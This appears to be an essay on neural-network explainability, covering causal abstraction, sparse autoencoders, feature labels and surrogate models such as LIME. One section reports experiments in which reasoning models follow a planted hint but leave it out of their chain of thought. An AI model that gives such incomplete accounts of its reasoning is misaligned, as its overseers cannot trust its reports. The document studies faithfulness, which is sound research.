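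They also made artificial activations from 3,200 features of their own choosing, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. How well an autoencoder reconstructs activations is therefore weak evidence that it has found the true features.

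### Planted hints

Some language models produce their own explanations. A *reasoning model* writes out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Researchers test whether these steps are faithful by planting a hint:

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
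3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

The hint is an intervention on the model's input, and the switch is evidence that the hint made a difference. A chain of thought that gives only other reasons leaves out a cause the researchers know about.

The best-known results come from Chen and colleagues (2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time in that study, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young repeated the experiment on twelve models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Two automated judges assessed the chains of thought in the 10,276 cases where a hint in the text had changed the answer. The first was a language model, which was asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched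 for telltale words and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of language models.

| Model | Faithful, first judge (%) | Faithful, second judge (%) | Second minus first (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | 7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 | 9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 96.0 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | 20.0 |
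| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 91.2 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | 30.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8 | 75.1 | 12.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9 | 67.4 | 6.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9 | 80.2 | 23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3 | 66.5 | 10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | −2.6 |

These rates are much higher than the earlier ones, but they don't show that models have improved. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in Young's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the company may have updated the model.

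The two judges also give different results for which hints models fail to acknowledge. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the first judge rated 53.9% of the chains of thought faithful and the second rated 97.3% faithful. This is probably because a chain can mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. The second judge accepts the mention as enough, while the first requires the chain to present the hint as a reason, which is closer to what we want to know.

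A model with a low reporting rate may still mislead people only rarely if it seldom follows cues. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) separates how often a model follows a cue from how often it reports doing so. Suppose one model follows the cue in 40 cases out of 100 and reports it in 30 of them, while another follows it in 10 and reports it in 2. The second model has a lower reporting rate, 20% compared with 75%, but it also has fewer unreported cases, 8 compared with 10.

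More mentions are not always better either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes attempts to make models mention cues more often by adjusting their activations. The adjustment might only make the cue more prominent to the model, which could then mention a cue that played no part in its answer or follow a misleading cue it would otherwise have ignored. Even with the adjustment, the rate of hidden cue use ranged from about 0.19 to 0.77, depending on the cue.

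*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible insofar as every explanation leaves out some causes, and leaving out a cause does not make an explanation false. A model that picks answer B after a sound calculation may have given a true account of why B is a good answer. But the researchers selected these cases because the model had switched to B. A chain of thought that omits the hint does not explain why the model chose B rather than its original answer, because the hint made the difference. The researchers did not, however, ask the models why they had switched.

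### How much should an explanation change?

The tests so far measure only whether an explanation changes when it should. Gebharter and Eronen's measure of proportionality can be used to score this if we treat the network's behaviour as the cause and the explanation as the effect. Suppose a network has four equally common versions, two that rely on the ears and two that rely on the sofa. The feature the network relies on then has 1 bit of entropy.

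| What the method produces | Information about what the network relies on (bits) | Joint entropy (bits) | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same map for every version | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| one map for "ears", another for "sofa" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a different map for each version | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| one of two maps, chosen by coin toss | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The method whose maps never change and the one whose maps change at random both score 0, and the method that also responds to irrelevant differences gets only partial credit. But the measure counts two maps as different whether they differ in one pixel or in all of them, so it can't be used to check whether a small change in the network led to a suitably small change in the map.

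To compare how much a network changes with how much its explanation changes, we need a measure of each. The number of changed weights is a poor measure for the network, because randomizing a whole layer can leave the scores much as they were, while a tiny change to one weight can flip a label that was already close to the borderline. It is better to measure how much the outputs change, as Binder and colleagues did when they compared 1,000 scores before and after. For the explanation, the results for integrated gradients show that two reasonable measures of similarity can lead to opposite conclusions. The hint experiments don't measure the size of either change. A hint that raises the probability of an answer from 45% to 55% and one that raises it from 5% to 95% can both cause a switch, and in both cases the judge records only whether the chain of thought passes.

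A more promising approach is to compare what the explanations imply about particular interventions. Suppose we change our two-pixel network to S = 3.1x₁ − x₂. Brightening the first pixel by 1 now raises the score by 3.1 instead of 3. The gradient also changes by 0.1, so the explanation has changed by as much as the dependence it describes. For a real network, we could cover each region of a picture in turn, before and after changing the weights, and check whether the map's predictions about the score shift as much as the score does. This lets us compare the two changes directly, but only for explanations that imply definite numbers. Many saliency maps show at most which regions matter more, so for them we could check only whether the order changes when it should.

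## At what level of detail should a neural network be explained?

We can also test an explanation of the steps inside a network by comparing what it implies about interventions with what actually happens. Suppose a network adds three numbers and always gets the right total. One explanation is that it adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. Another is that it starts by adding the last two. Both are much easier to follow than a list of weights, and both fit every total the network has produced. To choose between them, we have to look at the intermediate steps and decide how finely to describe them.

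*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) offers a general way to determine when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network, rather than just giving a plausible account of it.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

In *causal abstraction*, interventions on a simple model (here, the algorithm) match corresponding interventions on a detailed one (the network). Geiger and colleagues take from Woodward the idea that we explain an output by finding what makes a difference to it. They also use his test for direct dependence, which says that Y depends directly on X if changing X can change Y while everything else is held fixed at some values.

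We can turn a detailed model into a simpler one in three ways:

- by ignoring some variables entirely;
- by merging several variables into one, as temperature summarizes the motions of many molecules;
- by merging several values of a variable into one, as "red" covers both scarlet and crimson.

The simpler algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network only if two procedures always give the same result. In the first, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the outcome into the algorithm's variables. In the second, we translate the intervention into one on the algorithm, then run the algorithm. The details we drop must therefore be conditionally irrelevant: if two interventions on the network translate into the same intervention on the algorithm, they must lead to the same values of the algorithm's variables.

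### One swap in three networks

Researchers usually test for this with an *interchange intervention*, in which they run a network on one input but replace some of its activations with those it had on another input. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab introduces the method with a network that adds three numbers. Call the numbers x, y and z, and suppose our hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y. The test then goes as follows:

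1. Run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3). S is 3 and the total is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 0). S is 9 and the total is 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but set S to 9. The total is now 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Make the same swap in the network, using the activations that supposedly represent S, and see whether the output is 12.

Neither input adds up to 12, so the network is unlikely to output 12 unless those activations play the role of S. The table shows three small networks that add correctly, each with two units between the input and the output.

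| Network | First unit | Second unit | Output | Output after swapping the first unit | Output after swapping the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x + y | z | sum of the units | 12 | 3 |
| B | x | y + z | sum of the units | 9 | 6 |
| C | x + y − z | x + y + 3z | half the sum | 10.5 | 4.5 |

Network A passes when we swap its first unit. Network B fails because it adds the last two numbers first. Network C fails too if we swap one unit at a time, but it does contain S, spread over both units. If we call its activations h₁ and h₂, then

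S = (3h₁ + h₂)/4 and z = (h₂ − h₁)/4

On (1, 2, 3) the activations are 0 and 12, so S and z are both 3. To set S to 9 without changing z, we have to change both activations, to 6 and 18, and the output is then 12. Trained networks often spread information across units like this. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to cover such interventions.

A single swap could give the right answer by luck, so researchers make many and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. This is more demanding than an ordinary test. Network B gets every total right, but it would often fail when we swap activations.

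### Too fine and too coarse

Suppose x and y are digits from 0 to 9, and every pair is equally likely. We could describe what network A does with them in at least three ways.

| Variable | Possible values | Entropy (bits) | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| the pair (x, y) | 100 | 6.64 | 12 |
| S = x + y | 19 | 4.03 | 12 |
| whether S is above 5 | 2 | 0.74 | anything from 9 to 21 |

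The pair predicts the output as well as S does, but it distinguishes (4, 5) from (3, 6), a difference that doesn't affect the total. "S is above 5" leaves out information needed to predict the output. Activations from (4, 5, 0) and (4, 4, 0) both put S above 5, but inserting them gives outputs of 12 and 11. S groups the pairs exactly by their effect on the total, as causal feature learning would.

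Accuracy alone, however, gives us no reason to prefer S to the pair. Someone who claims that network A's first unit stores the pair also predicts an output of 12, and will be right about every other swap. The claim is still false, because the unit has an activation of 9 for both (4, 5) and (3, 6), so nobody could recover the pair from it. Causal abstraction rules the claim out because its definition requires a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's. The accuracy score only compares outputs, so, like Woodward's revised condition (P*), it does not penalize superfluous detail.

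The right amount of detail also depends on what we want to explain. If z is fixed at 3 and we want to know why the total was above 8, "because S was above 5" is enough, and the exact value of S is too specific.

Real networks rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly. Suppose a network adds correctly except that it gives 17 for 9 + 9. An algorithm that includes this exception matches the network exactly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, suggest that in a case like this, plain addition may still explain more. If further training tends to correct the error, for instance, plain addition describes what the network would come to compute. It also lets us describe the 17 as a mistake, which we couldn't do if our account of the network included the exception. So there can be reasons to accept a less accurate algorithm other than saving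 time or memory.

### When any algorithm fits

To find S in network C, we had to combine its activations in a particular way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if we may combine activations in any way we like, provided that we can undo it afterwards. They prove that almost any network that performs a task then matches any algorithm for that task. Their proof makes five assumptions:

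- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- every layer keeps all the information about the input;
- at every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output;
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network gives the right outputs for the task.

Network B shows why the second assumption matters. Its activations are 1 and 5 for both (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2), but after our swap the algorithm predicts 12 for one input and 11 for the other. No mapping can produce two outputs from the same activations. If a layer keeps everything about the input, a complicated enough mapping can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would output, and select activations that produce that output. Sutter and colleagues show that language models with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding.

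The proof shows only that such a mapping exists, so they also tried to learn mappings from data. One task uses two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An algorithm for it compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. When they allowed only linear mappings, which add up activations in fixed proportions as we did for network C, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer of a small trained network, which seems to indicate where the network stores the comparisons. More flexible mappings gave no such indication, because their accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. These mappings reached more than 80% accuracy even in networks with random weights.

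They then turned to language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out whether the person acting in the second sentence was named first or second, then picks the other person. With a flexible mapping, accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover such models, since it assumes that the network gives the right outputs.

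This is Franklin-Hall's problem with "red, or food, or tickling" again, this time with no limits on how researchers may group a network's activations. The result is worse in one respect, because a sufficiently complicated mapping can do the calculation itself, and the algorithm then describes the mapping more than the network. Franklin-Hall's list is at least true, since food would make the pigeon peck.

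### Restricting the mapping

An obvious restriction is to allow only linear mappings. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that rotating the activations was enough to reveal both comparisons in a network trained on the matching task, although researchers had found no match when they assigned whole units to the algorithm's variables. They know of no variable that a large pretrained language model has been shown to represent non-linearly. But some small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, store a symbol's position in the size of their activations, so no linear mapping can separate the positions.

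The restriction resembles Rubenstein's cohesion requirement. If a linear mapping gives S, all the activations for which S is above 5 lie on the same side of a flat boundary, and a straight line between any two of them stays on that side. This is the stricter version of cohesion, which excluded both "red or green" and "red or tickled". With an unrestricted mapping, the activations that count as "S is above 5" could be scattered anywhere.

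But even with linear mappings, we can find steps that a network doesn't carry out. Suppose three units copy x, y and z, and an output unit adds all three at once. Nothing in this network computes x + y separately, but we can linearly redescribe its activations as x + y, y and z. To set x + y to 9 while keeping y at 2 and z at 3, we set the first unit to 7, and the output is 12. The same method works for y + z and x + z, so all three orders of addition pass the test. It seems better to say that this network has no order of addition than that it has all three.

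Geiger, Harding and Icard give a similar example with the matching task. A circuit compares the first pair and separately computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It never compares the second pair by itself, but we can infer that comparison from the other two results. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. We can therefore redescribe the circuit as making both comparisons. But under this redescription, changing the first comparison while leaving the second alone requires us to rewrite the rule for the final answer, not just change an activation.

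Other proposals limit the mapping to natural properties of the network, or require independent grounds for saying what its internal states represent. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that these proposals go beyond interventionism, which concerns only what we can change and what would happen if we changed it. They are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm under any mapping that gives us this kind of control, but they deny that every such mapping is a good explanation. We usually want to predict what a network will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after more training, and a mapping that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to help.

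Some evidence supports this test. When Sutter and colleagues learned a mapping from sentences with one set of names and tried it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low. The mapping had apparently adapted to particular names, so we learned little from it about how the model chooses between names. In contrast, Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict when a model would get new versions of a task right. One task was to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and a new version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

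Testing on new inputs has the advantage that we don't have to decide beforehand whether networks represent things linearly, but it doesn't settle every case. In the network that adds three numbers at once, our redescription works for every possible input, even though the network doesn't calculate x + y first. S is the right amount of detail for predicting the total in this network too, but it would be wrong to infer that the network calculates S in a separate step.

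### Features that split

So far someone has had to propose the variable S before testing it. Researchers use sparse autoencoders partly to avoid this, because training finds the features for them. But they still choose the size of the *dictionary*, the full set of features, which affects how specific the features are. In one example, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded text within base64. Researchers call this *feature splitting*, and it resembles moving from "red" to "scarlet" and "crimson".

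*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues against the idea that a large enough dictionary would end the splitting and leave us with the model's true features. The paper calls a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete, and made of features that we can't break down further.

To test for completeness, they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. The reconstruction of the activations improved if a feature supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked, and got worse if the feature only repeated what was already there. Many features improved it. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features for the language model GPT-2 had one for the phrase "make sure", and a dictionary of 768 had nothing similar. On text where this feature was active, the error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 for the smaller dictionary,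 but only from 2.23 to 2.52 for the larger one. So small dictionaries leave some things out, as well as describing others more coarsely.

Large dictionaries have a different problem, which Leask and colleagues illustrate with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six features, and a blue square activates two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training penalizes feature activity, so it favours the nine combinations, although they contain no new information. "Blue square" is more specific than "blue" because it adds a shape, not because it describes the colour more precisely, as "scarlet" does compared with "red".

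To see whether real features are combinations, they trained another autoencoder on the patterns of 49,152 GPT-2 features. It described each pattern with about four components out of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein had components for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's components picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that many features have meaningful parts. But the components accounted for only 55% of the variation in the patterns, so the result doesn't show that the Einstein feature is nothing more than these parts.

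Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and leave open whether a canonical set exists. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits the task. Proportionality gives a reason for this advice. The single broad feature may be enough to explain why a model continued in base64 rather than English, while the three narrow ones may better explain why the next character was a digit rather than a letter. We should split a feature when its parts have different effects on whatever we are explaining. Standard training doesn't test for such differences, because it rewards accurate reconstruction and low activity, neither of which depends on how the features affect the model's output.

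### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Whatever the size of the dictionary, someone has to describe each feature in words, and the description can be too specific or too general. Suppose a feature is active whenever a passage is about dogs. We test three labels on 200 passages, of which 40 are about dogs (including 10 about poodles), 60 are about other animals, and 100 don't mention animals. A judge uses only the label to pick the passages in which the feature should be active.

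| Label | Passages picked | Active passages found | Wrong picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| poodles | 10 | 10 of 40 | 0 |
| dogs | 40 | 40 of 40 | 0 |
| animals | 100 | 40 of 40 | 60 |

The label "poodles" is too narrow and misses some passages, because a passage doesn't have to be about poodles to activate the feature. The label "animals" is too broad and leads to picking passages that don't activate the feature, because being about animals is not enough. These two errors correspond to the two halves of Yablo's definition.

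The penalties depend on which passages we include. If we leave out the 60 about other animals, "animals" gets a perfect score. If the only active passages we include are those where the feature is strongest, and these happen to be about poodles, "poodles" gets a perfect score too. List and Menzies's definition had the same weakness, since "scarlet" passed if the trainer's only other card was green. A good test therefore needs near misses, such as passages about wolves, as well as passages in which the feature is only weakly active. Leask and colleagues wrote their descriptions from passages that activated each feature to varying degrees, but the four wrong options in their multiple-choice test were random features. "German" and "scientist" are enough to distinguish Einstein from rugby and mobile phones, but not from Max Planck.

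### How many what-if questions should an explanation answer?

A label describes when a feature is active, but not how the network's output would change if it weren't. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman 2023) applies Woodward's account of explanation to what-if questions like this. Answering one of them correctly is enough for a minimal explanation, but a better explanation answers a wider range of them, and more accurately. Philosophers often call this an explanation's *depth*.

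By this standard, some common tools give rather shallow explanations. A rejected loan applicant might learn from a program that she would have got the loan if her income had been 3,000 euros higher. This covers only one alternative case, so she doesn't learn whether paying off a debt would also have worked. Other programs give a rule that covers similar rejected applicants. Buijsman objects that such a rule leaves out how the output changes. He also stresses that the question needs a contrast, which most tools don't let users specify.

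We cannot use depth alone to decide when to stop adding detail. With the full list of weights, we could answer every what-if question about a network, so that list would be the deepest explanation. Buijsman raises a related worry about accounts that explain a system by its mechanism. On these accounts, an explanation should include only the causally relevant parts, but every weight in a neural network may have some influence on the output. Conditional irrelevance helps here. In network A, x and y both influence the total, but once we know S, we can ignore how S divides between x and y.

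### Do neural networks have causes in them?

Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, later argued that explanations of this kind are not strictly causal. A machine-learning system approximates a mathematical function, and on his view we want to understand that function. The system is also software, which he regards as an abstract set of instructions that many computers can carry out. Causal processes occur only in the computers. If a faulty chip produces the wrong label, the network is not at fault.

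Buijsman thinks we can still ask what-if questions, because the output of a function depends on its input even if the dependence isn't causal. He removes the word "cause" from Woodward's conditions on interventions and argues that changes to a network can still meet them. For example, a change to the input can affect the output only by way of the function.

Buijsman's account makes it harder to say why explanations run in one direction. The equation S = x + y also implies that x = S − y, and some tools work backwards from a desired output to the smallest change in the input that would produce it. Yet we use the numbers to explain the sum, not the reverse. Buijsman appeals to the order in which a computer has to carry out the steps. In our swap, for example, setting S to 9 changed the total but left x and y at 1 and 2. He accepts that this answer doesn't work for everything. A theorem shows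 that, when one group has a higher rate of disease than another, a test generally can't satisfy three common measures of fairness at once. This explains why developers face a trade-off, but it doesn't describe a sequence of steps in a computer.

Geiger, Harding and Icard's view suggests a reply to Buijsman, whom they do not discuss. They hold that we can understand computational models as causal models, as programmers already do when they look for the line of code that caused an error. They also say that any precise claim about a physical system carrying out a computation, even a brain, has to start with a mathematical model of that system. Neural networks are therefore not unusual in being describable as functions. We also use an equation, *Peck* = *Red*, to represent a pigeon. Similarly, when we ask why a photograph got the label "cat" this morning, we are asking about an event in a particular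 computer, and the network's equations describe that event if the hardware worked properly.

This seems right for particular outputs, while Buijsman's view fits general facts such as the fairness theorem better. The choice between the two views makes little difference to how much detail an explanation should give. Whether we call the dependence causal or mathematical, the total in network A depends on x and y only through S, so an explanation that cites both x and y is more specific than it needs to be.

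## Can a simple surrogate explain a complex machine-learning model?

Interchange interventions require access to a network's activations, which a rejected loan applicant can't see and couldn't interpret. Other methods need only the inputs and outputs. One explains a complex model by fitting a simple one, called a *surrogate model*, to its outputs. Critics object that a surrogate works differently from the original and sometimes gives different answers. Defenders reply that an ideal gas also differs from a real one, and physicists still learn from the ideal gas law.

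### Fitting a line near one applicant

The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes how it explains a single decision:

1. Take the input that led to the decision, such as a loan application or a photograph.
2. Make many altered copies, for example by changing the applicant's income or covering parts of the photograph with grey.
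3. Ask the original model for its output on each copy.
4. Fit a linear model to these outputs, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original.
5. Report which features have the most influence in the linear model.

Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant the score

score = 12c − 2c² + m

where c is the number of loans she has had before and m is her income in thousands of euros. It approves scores of 45 or more. A few past loans raise the score, but many lower it. An applicant with one past loan and an income of 30,000 euros scores 40, so the model rejects her.

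To explain this, we ask the model about nine applicants, with 0, 1 or 2 past loans and incomes of 29,000, 30,000 or 31,000. One of them is the real applicant. We halve an applicant's weight for each of the two numbers that differs from hers. The linear model that fits best is

surrogate score = 1 + 8c + m

The surrogate makes the same decision as the model for all nine. The table shows what happens further away, with income fixed at 30,000.

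| Past loans | Model's score | Model's decision | Surrogate's score | Surrogate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | reject | 31 | reject |
| 1 | 40 | reject | 39 | reject |
| 2 | 46 | approve | 47 | approve |
| 5 | 40 | reject | 71 | approve |
| 6 | 30 | reject | 79 | approve |

Near the real applicant, another past loan raises the model's score, as the surrogate implies. But going from five loans to six lowers the model's score by 10, while the surrogate still adds 8.

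### Must a surrogate be wrong?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that surrogate explanations "must be wrong". Her reasoning, quoted in Páez's *Axe the X in XAI*, is that if an explanation agreed with the original model in every case, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that is simpler than its target therefore disagrees with it somewhere, and to that extent gives a false account of it. *SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) cites tests in which even the best method of this type only approached 85% agreement with the original model, and LIME often did worse.

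Rudin recommends using simple models for high-stakes decisions in the first place, which is good advice where a simple model is accurate enough. But her argument doesn't show that everything we learn from a surrogate is false. Our surrogate never gets a score exactly right, but it lets us answer some what-if questions correctly. We can infer from it that a second past loan would have raised the applicant's score and that the lender would then have approved her.

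Other critics worry that surrogates give people the illusion of understanding. Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and states it as an argument with three premises:

1. A surrogate computes a different function from the original model.
2. It sometimes gives different outputs.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

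He accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because idealized scientific models have the same two faults. For example, vampire bats need to feed every night, and a bat that has found no food may get blood from one that has. Biologists explain how this sharing could evolve with a model in which pairs of bats repeatedly choose whether to help each other. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No real bat population is like this, but the model still shows how sharing can benefit bats in the long run.

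On Fleisher's view, a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation that contains information about causal patterns and is able to use that information. He lists three benefits of idealization, which are also signs that a false assumption is an idealization and not just a mistake:

- *Simplification*: the assumption makes the model easier to follow.
- *Flagging*: an obviously false value, often zero, tells the reader that a factor makes no difference.
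- *Focusing*: the model leaves out factors that do make a difference, so that one pattern is easier to see.

These signs are not enough, since a model can be simple and still wrong. Fleisher also expects surrogates to meet the usual scientific standards, such as fitting the evidence and making good predictions, and he admits that many may not meet them yet. LIME and a rival method, SHAP, can pick out different features as the most important for the same decision. He concludes only that there is no objection in principle to explaining a model with a surrogate, and his examples from science support that much.

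### Giving up completeness

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that an explanation often doesn't have to be complete or follow the model's actual calculations to help people judge whether a decision was justified. If a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know its two or three main reasons, and scans of the councillors' brains would not help them. Zerilli sees no reason to demand more of a machine that takes over a human's job. He thinks an explanation is usually good enough if it is brief and lets us predict what the system will do.

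LIME, for example, showed that a network for telling wolves from huskies relied on whether there was snow in the picture. That is enough to reject the basis for the network's classifications, even if we know nothing about its weights. Zerilli accepts that engineers need more detail to repair a faulty system. We may also need more detail when a system relies on a correlation that nobody can make sense of.

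However, an explanation can predict well and still cite the wrong cause. Zerilli considers a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race. A surrogate that cites race might predict the model's scores accurately. He thinks it would be somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it picks up a real correlation. But by the interventionist standard, race is not a cause of the score, because changing race while keeping age and record the same would not change the score. Someone who wants to challenge the score needs to know this, because removing race from the data would not help.

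In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez prefers surrogates that cover a whole model to those that cover a single decision. He calls a whole-model surrogate a *toy surrogate model* if it is simple enough for non-experts, like a short list of rules or a small decision tree. For our lender, it could be the rule "approve people with two to four past loans if they earn at least 29,000 euros, and everyone else if they earn at least 35,000".

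| Past loans | Lowest income the model approves | Lowest income the rule approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45,000 | 35,000 |
| 1 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| 2 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 29,000 |
| 4 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 5 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| 6 | 45,000 | 35,000 |

The rule makes mistakes, but unlike the linear surrogate it shows that both too few and too many past loans count against an applicant. Someone with four past loans and an income of 30,000 can learn from it that the lender would reject her if she took out a fifth.

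For Páez, understanding a system means being able to use it and draw inferences about it, so a surrogate only has to be "true enough" for its users' purposes. He prefers to speak of "understandable AI" rather than explanation. But he also says that toy surrogates can be much less accurate than the original, and that a small change in the training data can change a whole decision tree. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in work on detecting fake reviews, and warns against both faithful explanations that nobody can use and user-friendly ones with little connection to what the model did.

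### Showing that the rest doesn't matter

On Batterman and Rice's account, a caricature explains only once someone has demonstrated that the details it omits are irrelevant. For the ideal gas law, physicists can do this. Sullivan's example is the virial equation, which adds corrections for the interactions between molecules:

PV = nRT(1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …)

Here P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature, n the amount of gas and R a constant. B describes the effect of interactions between pairs of molecules, and C the effect of interactions among three. If we halve the density n/V, the first correction halves and the second falls to a quarter. In a thin enough gas, all the corrections become negligible, leaving the ideal gas law. The equation also shows where the law fails, because the corrections grow as we compress the gas.

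We can do the same for the lender's model, because we know its formula. If the applicant with one past loan had had δ more, her score would have changed by

8δ − 2δ²

The surrogate keeps the first term and drops the second, so it becomes less accurate as the second term grows relative to the first. For one extra loan, the dropped term is a quarter as large as the one it keeps. For four extra loans, the two terms cancel out.

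With a real network, we seldom have a formula short enough to analyse like this. LIME's evidence comes from the altered copies, and agreement on those copies doesn't show that the omitted features are irrelevant. Consider another applicant who earns 30,000 but has three past loans. The model gives her a score of 48 and approves her. If we fit a surrogate to her and her neighbours in the same way, it agrees with the model about all nine applicants but gives past loans a coefficient of zero, because having one more loan lowers her score as much as having one fewer. Yet the model would reject her if she had two more loans or two fewer.

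Fleisher could reply that this is focusing rather than flagging, since LIME deliberately ignores large changes. But flagging a factor means treating it as irrelevant, while focusing means setting it aside even though it matters, and the applicant sees the same zero in both cases. Fleisher considers the worry that physicists can derive their idealized laws from more accurate ones, and he answers that flagging doesn't require such a derivation. That may be right, but then we need some other evidence that the factor is irrelevant.

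The obvious test of a surrogate is whether the features it omits are conditionally irrelevant. We hold the features it cites fixed, vary all the others over the range the explanation is supposed to cover, and see whether the decision changes. However, 20 features with only two values each have more than a million combinations, and many of these may describe impossible people. The model may also treat invented cases differently from real ones. Sullivan cites researchers who hid a model's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP. A dishonest lender could do this with a model that detects invented applicants and discriminates only against real ones.

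*Learning from learning machines* (2021) calls for surrogates validated against counterfactual cases, and describes finding ways to validate them as an open "grand challenge".

### Idealization or deception?

Sullivan argues that we can't tell whether a surrogate is acceptable just by measuring how accurate it is. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM had a model of nitrogen pollution in which nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The cut-off saved computing time, but people wanted to know how much of the pollution came from farms, and the cut-off made that share look too large. The modellers later had to remove it.

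Her framework, SIDEs, is meant to separate idealizations from deceptive explanations. It has five parts, which the table applies to our first loan applicant.

| What to specify | Example for the loan surrogate |
|---|---|
| the purpose of the idealization | to help her find out what would have changed the decision |
| the practice it belongs to, and why that practice is justified | minimalist idealization, which distorts only what makes no difference |
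| the ideals behind the practice | simplicity, and identifying what makes a difference |
| the rules for checking whether it meets those ideals | within one past loan of her own number, nothing the surrogate omits may change the decision |
| what users will see | "A second past loan would have been enough. This does not apply to five or more." |

Researchers check whether an explanation method matches the model, resists manipulation and satisfies users. According to Sullivan, these checks can expose a method's limitations, but they don't show whether a given distortion is harmful or useful. Judging that requires rules that follow from the explanation's purpose. She applies Strevens's minimalist standard and finds that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations often fail it.

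This kind of failure can be unintentional. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) lists both technical limitations and malicious intent as sources of deceptive explanations. Sullivan's framework is useful because it requires developers to state what they are claiming, but they still have to check those claims. We could apply the rule in the table easily only because we knew the lender's formula.

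### From the model to the world

Even a surrogate that passed all these tests would describe only the model. The lender's model lowers the scores of people with six past loans, but that doesn't show that such people are worse at repaying. Oh and Jin consider what scientists may conclude from a faithful explanation of an accurate model. On a strong reading, the explanation shows how the phenomenon actually works, while on a weak reading it shows only how the phenomenon might work.

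One of their examples concerns networks that detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on images their developers had set aside for testing. Saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the markers that distinguish the left side of the body from the right. A further test confirmed this: swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches did. The markers have nothing to do with the disease, but the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

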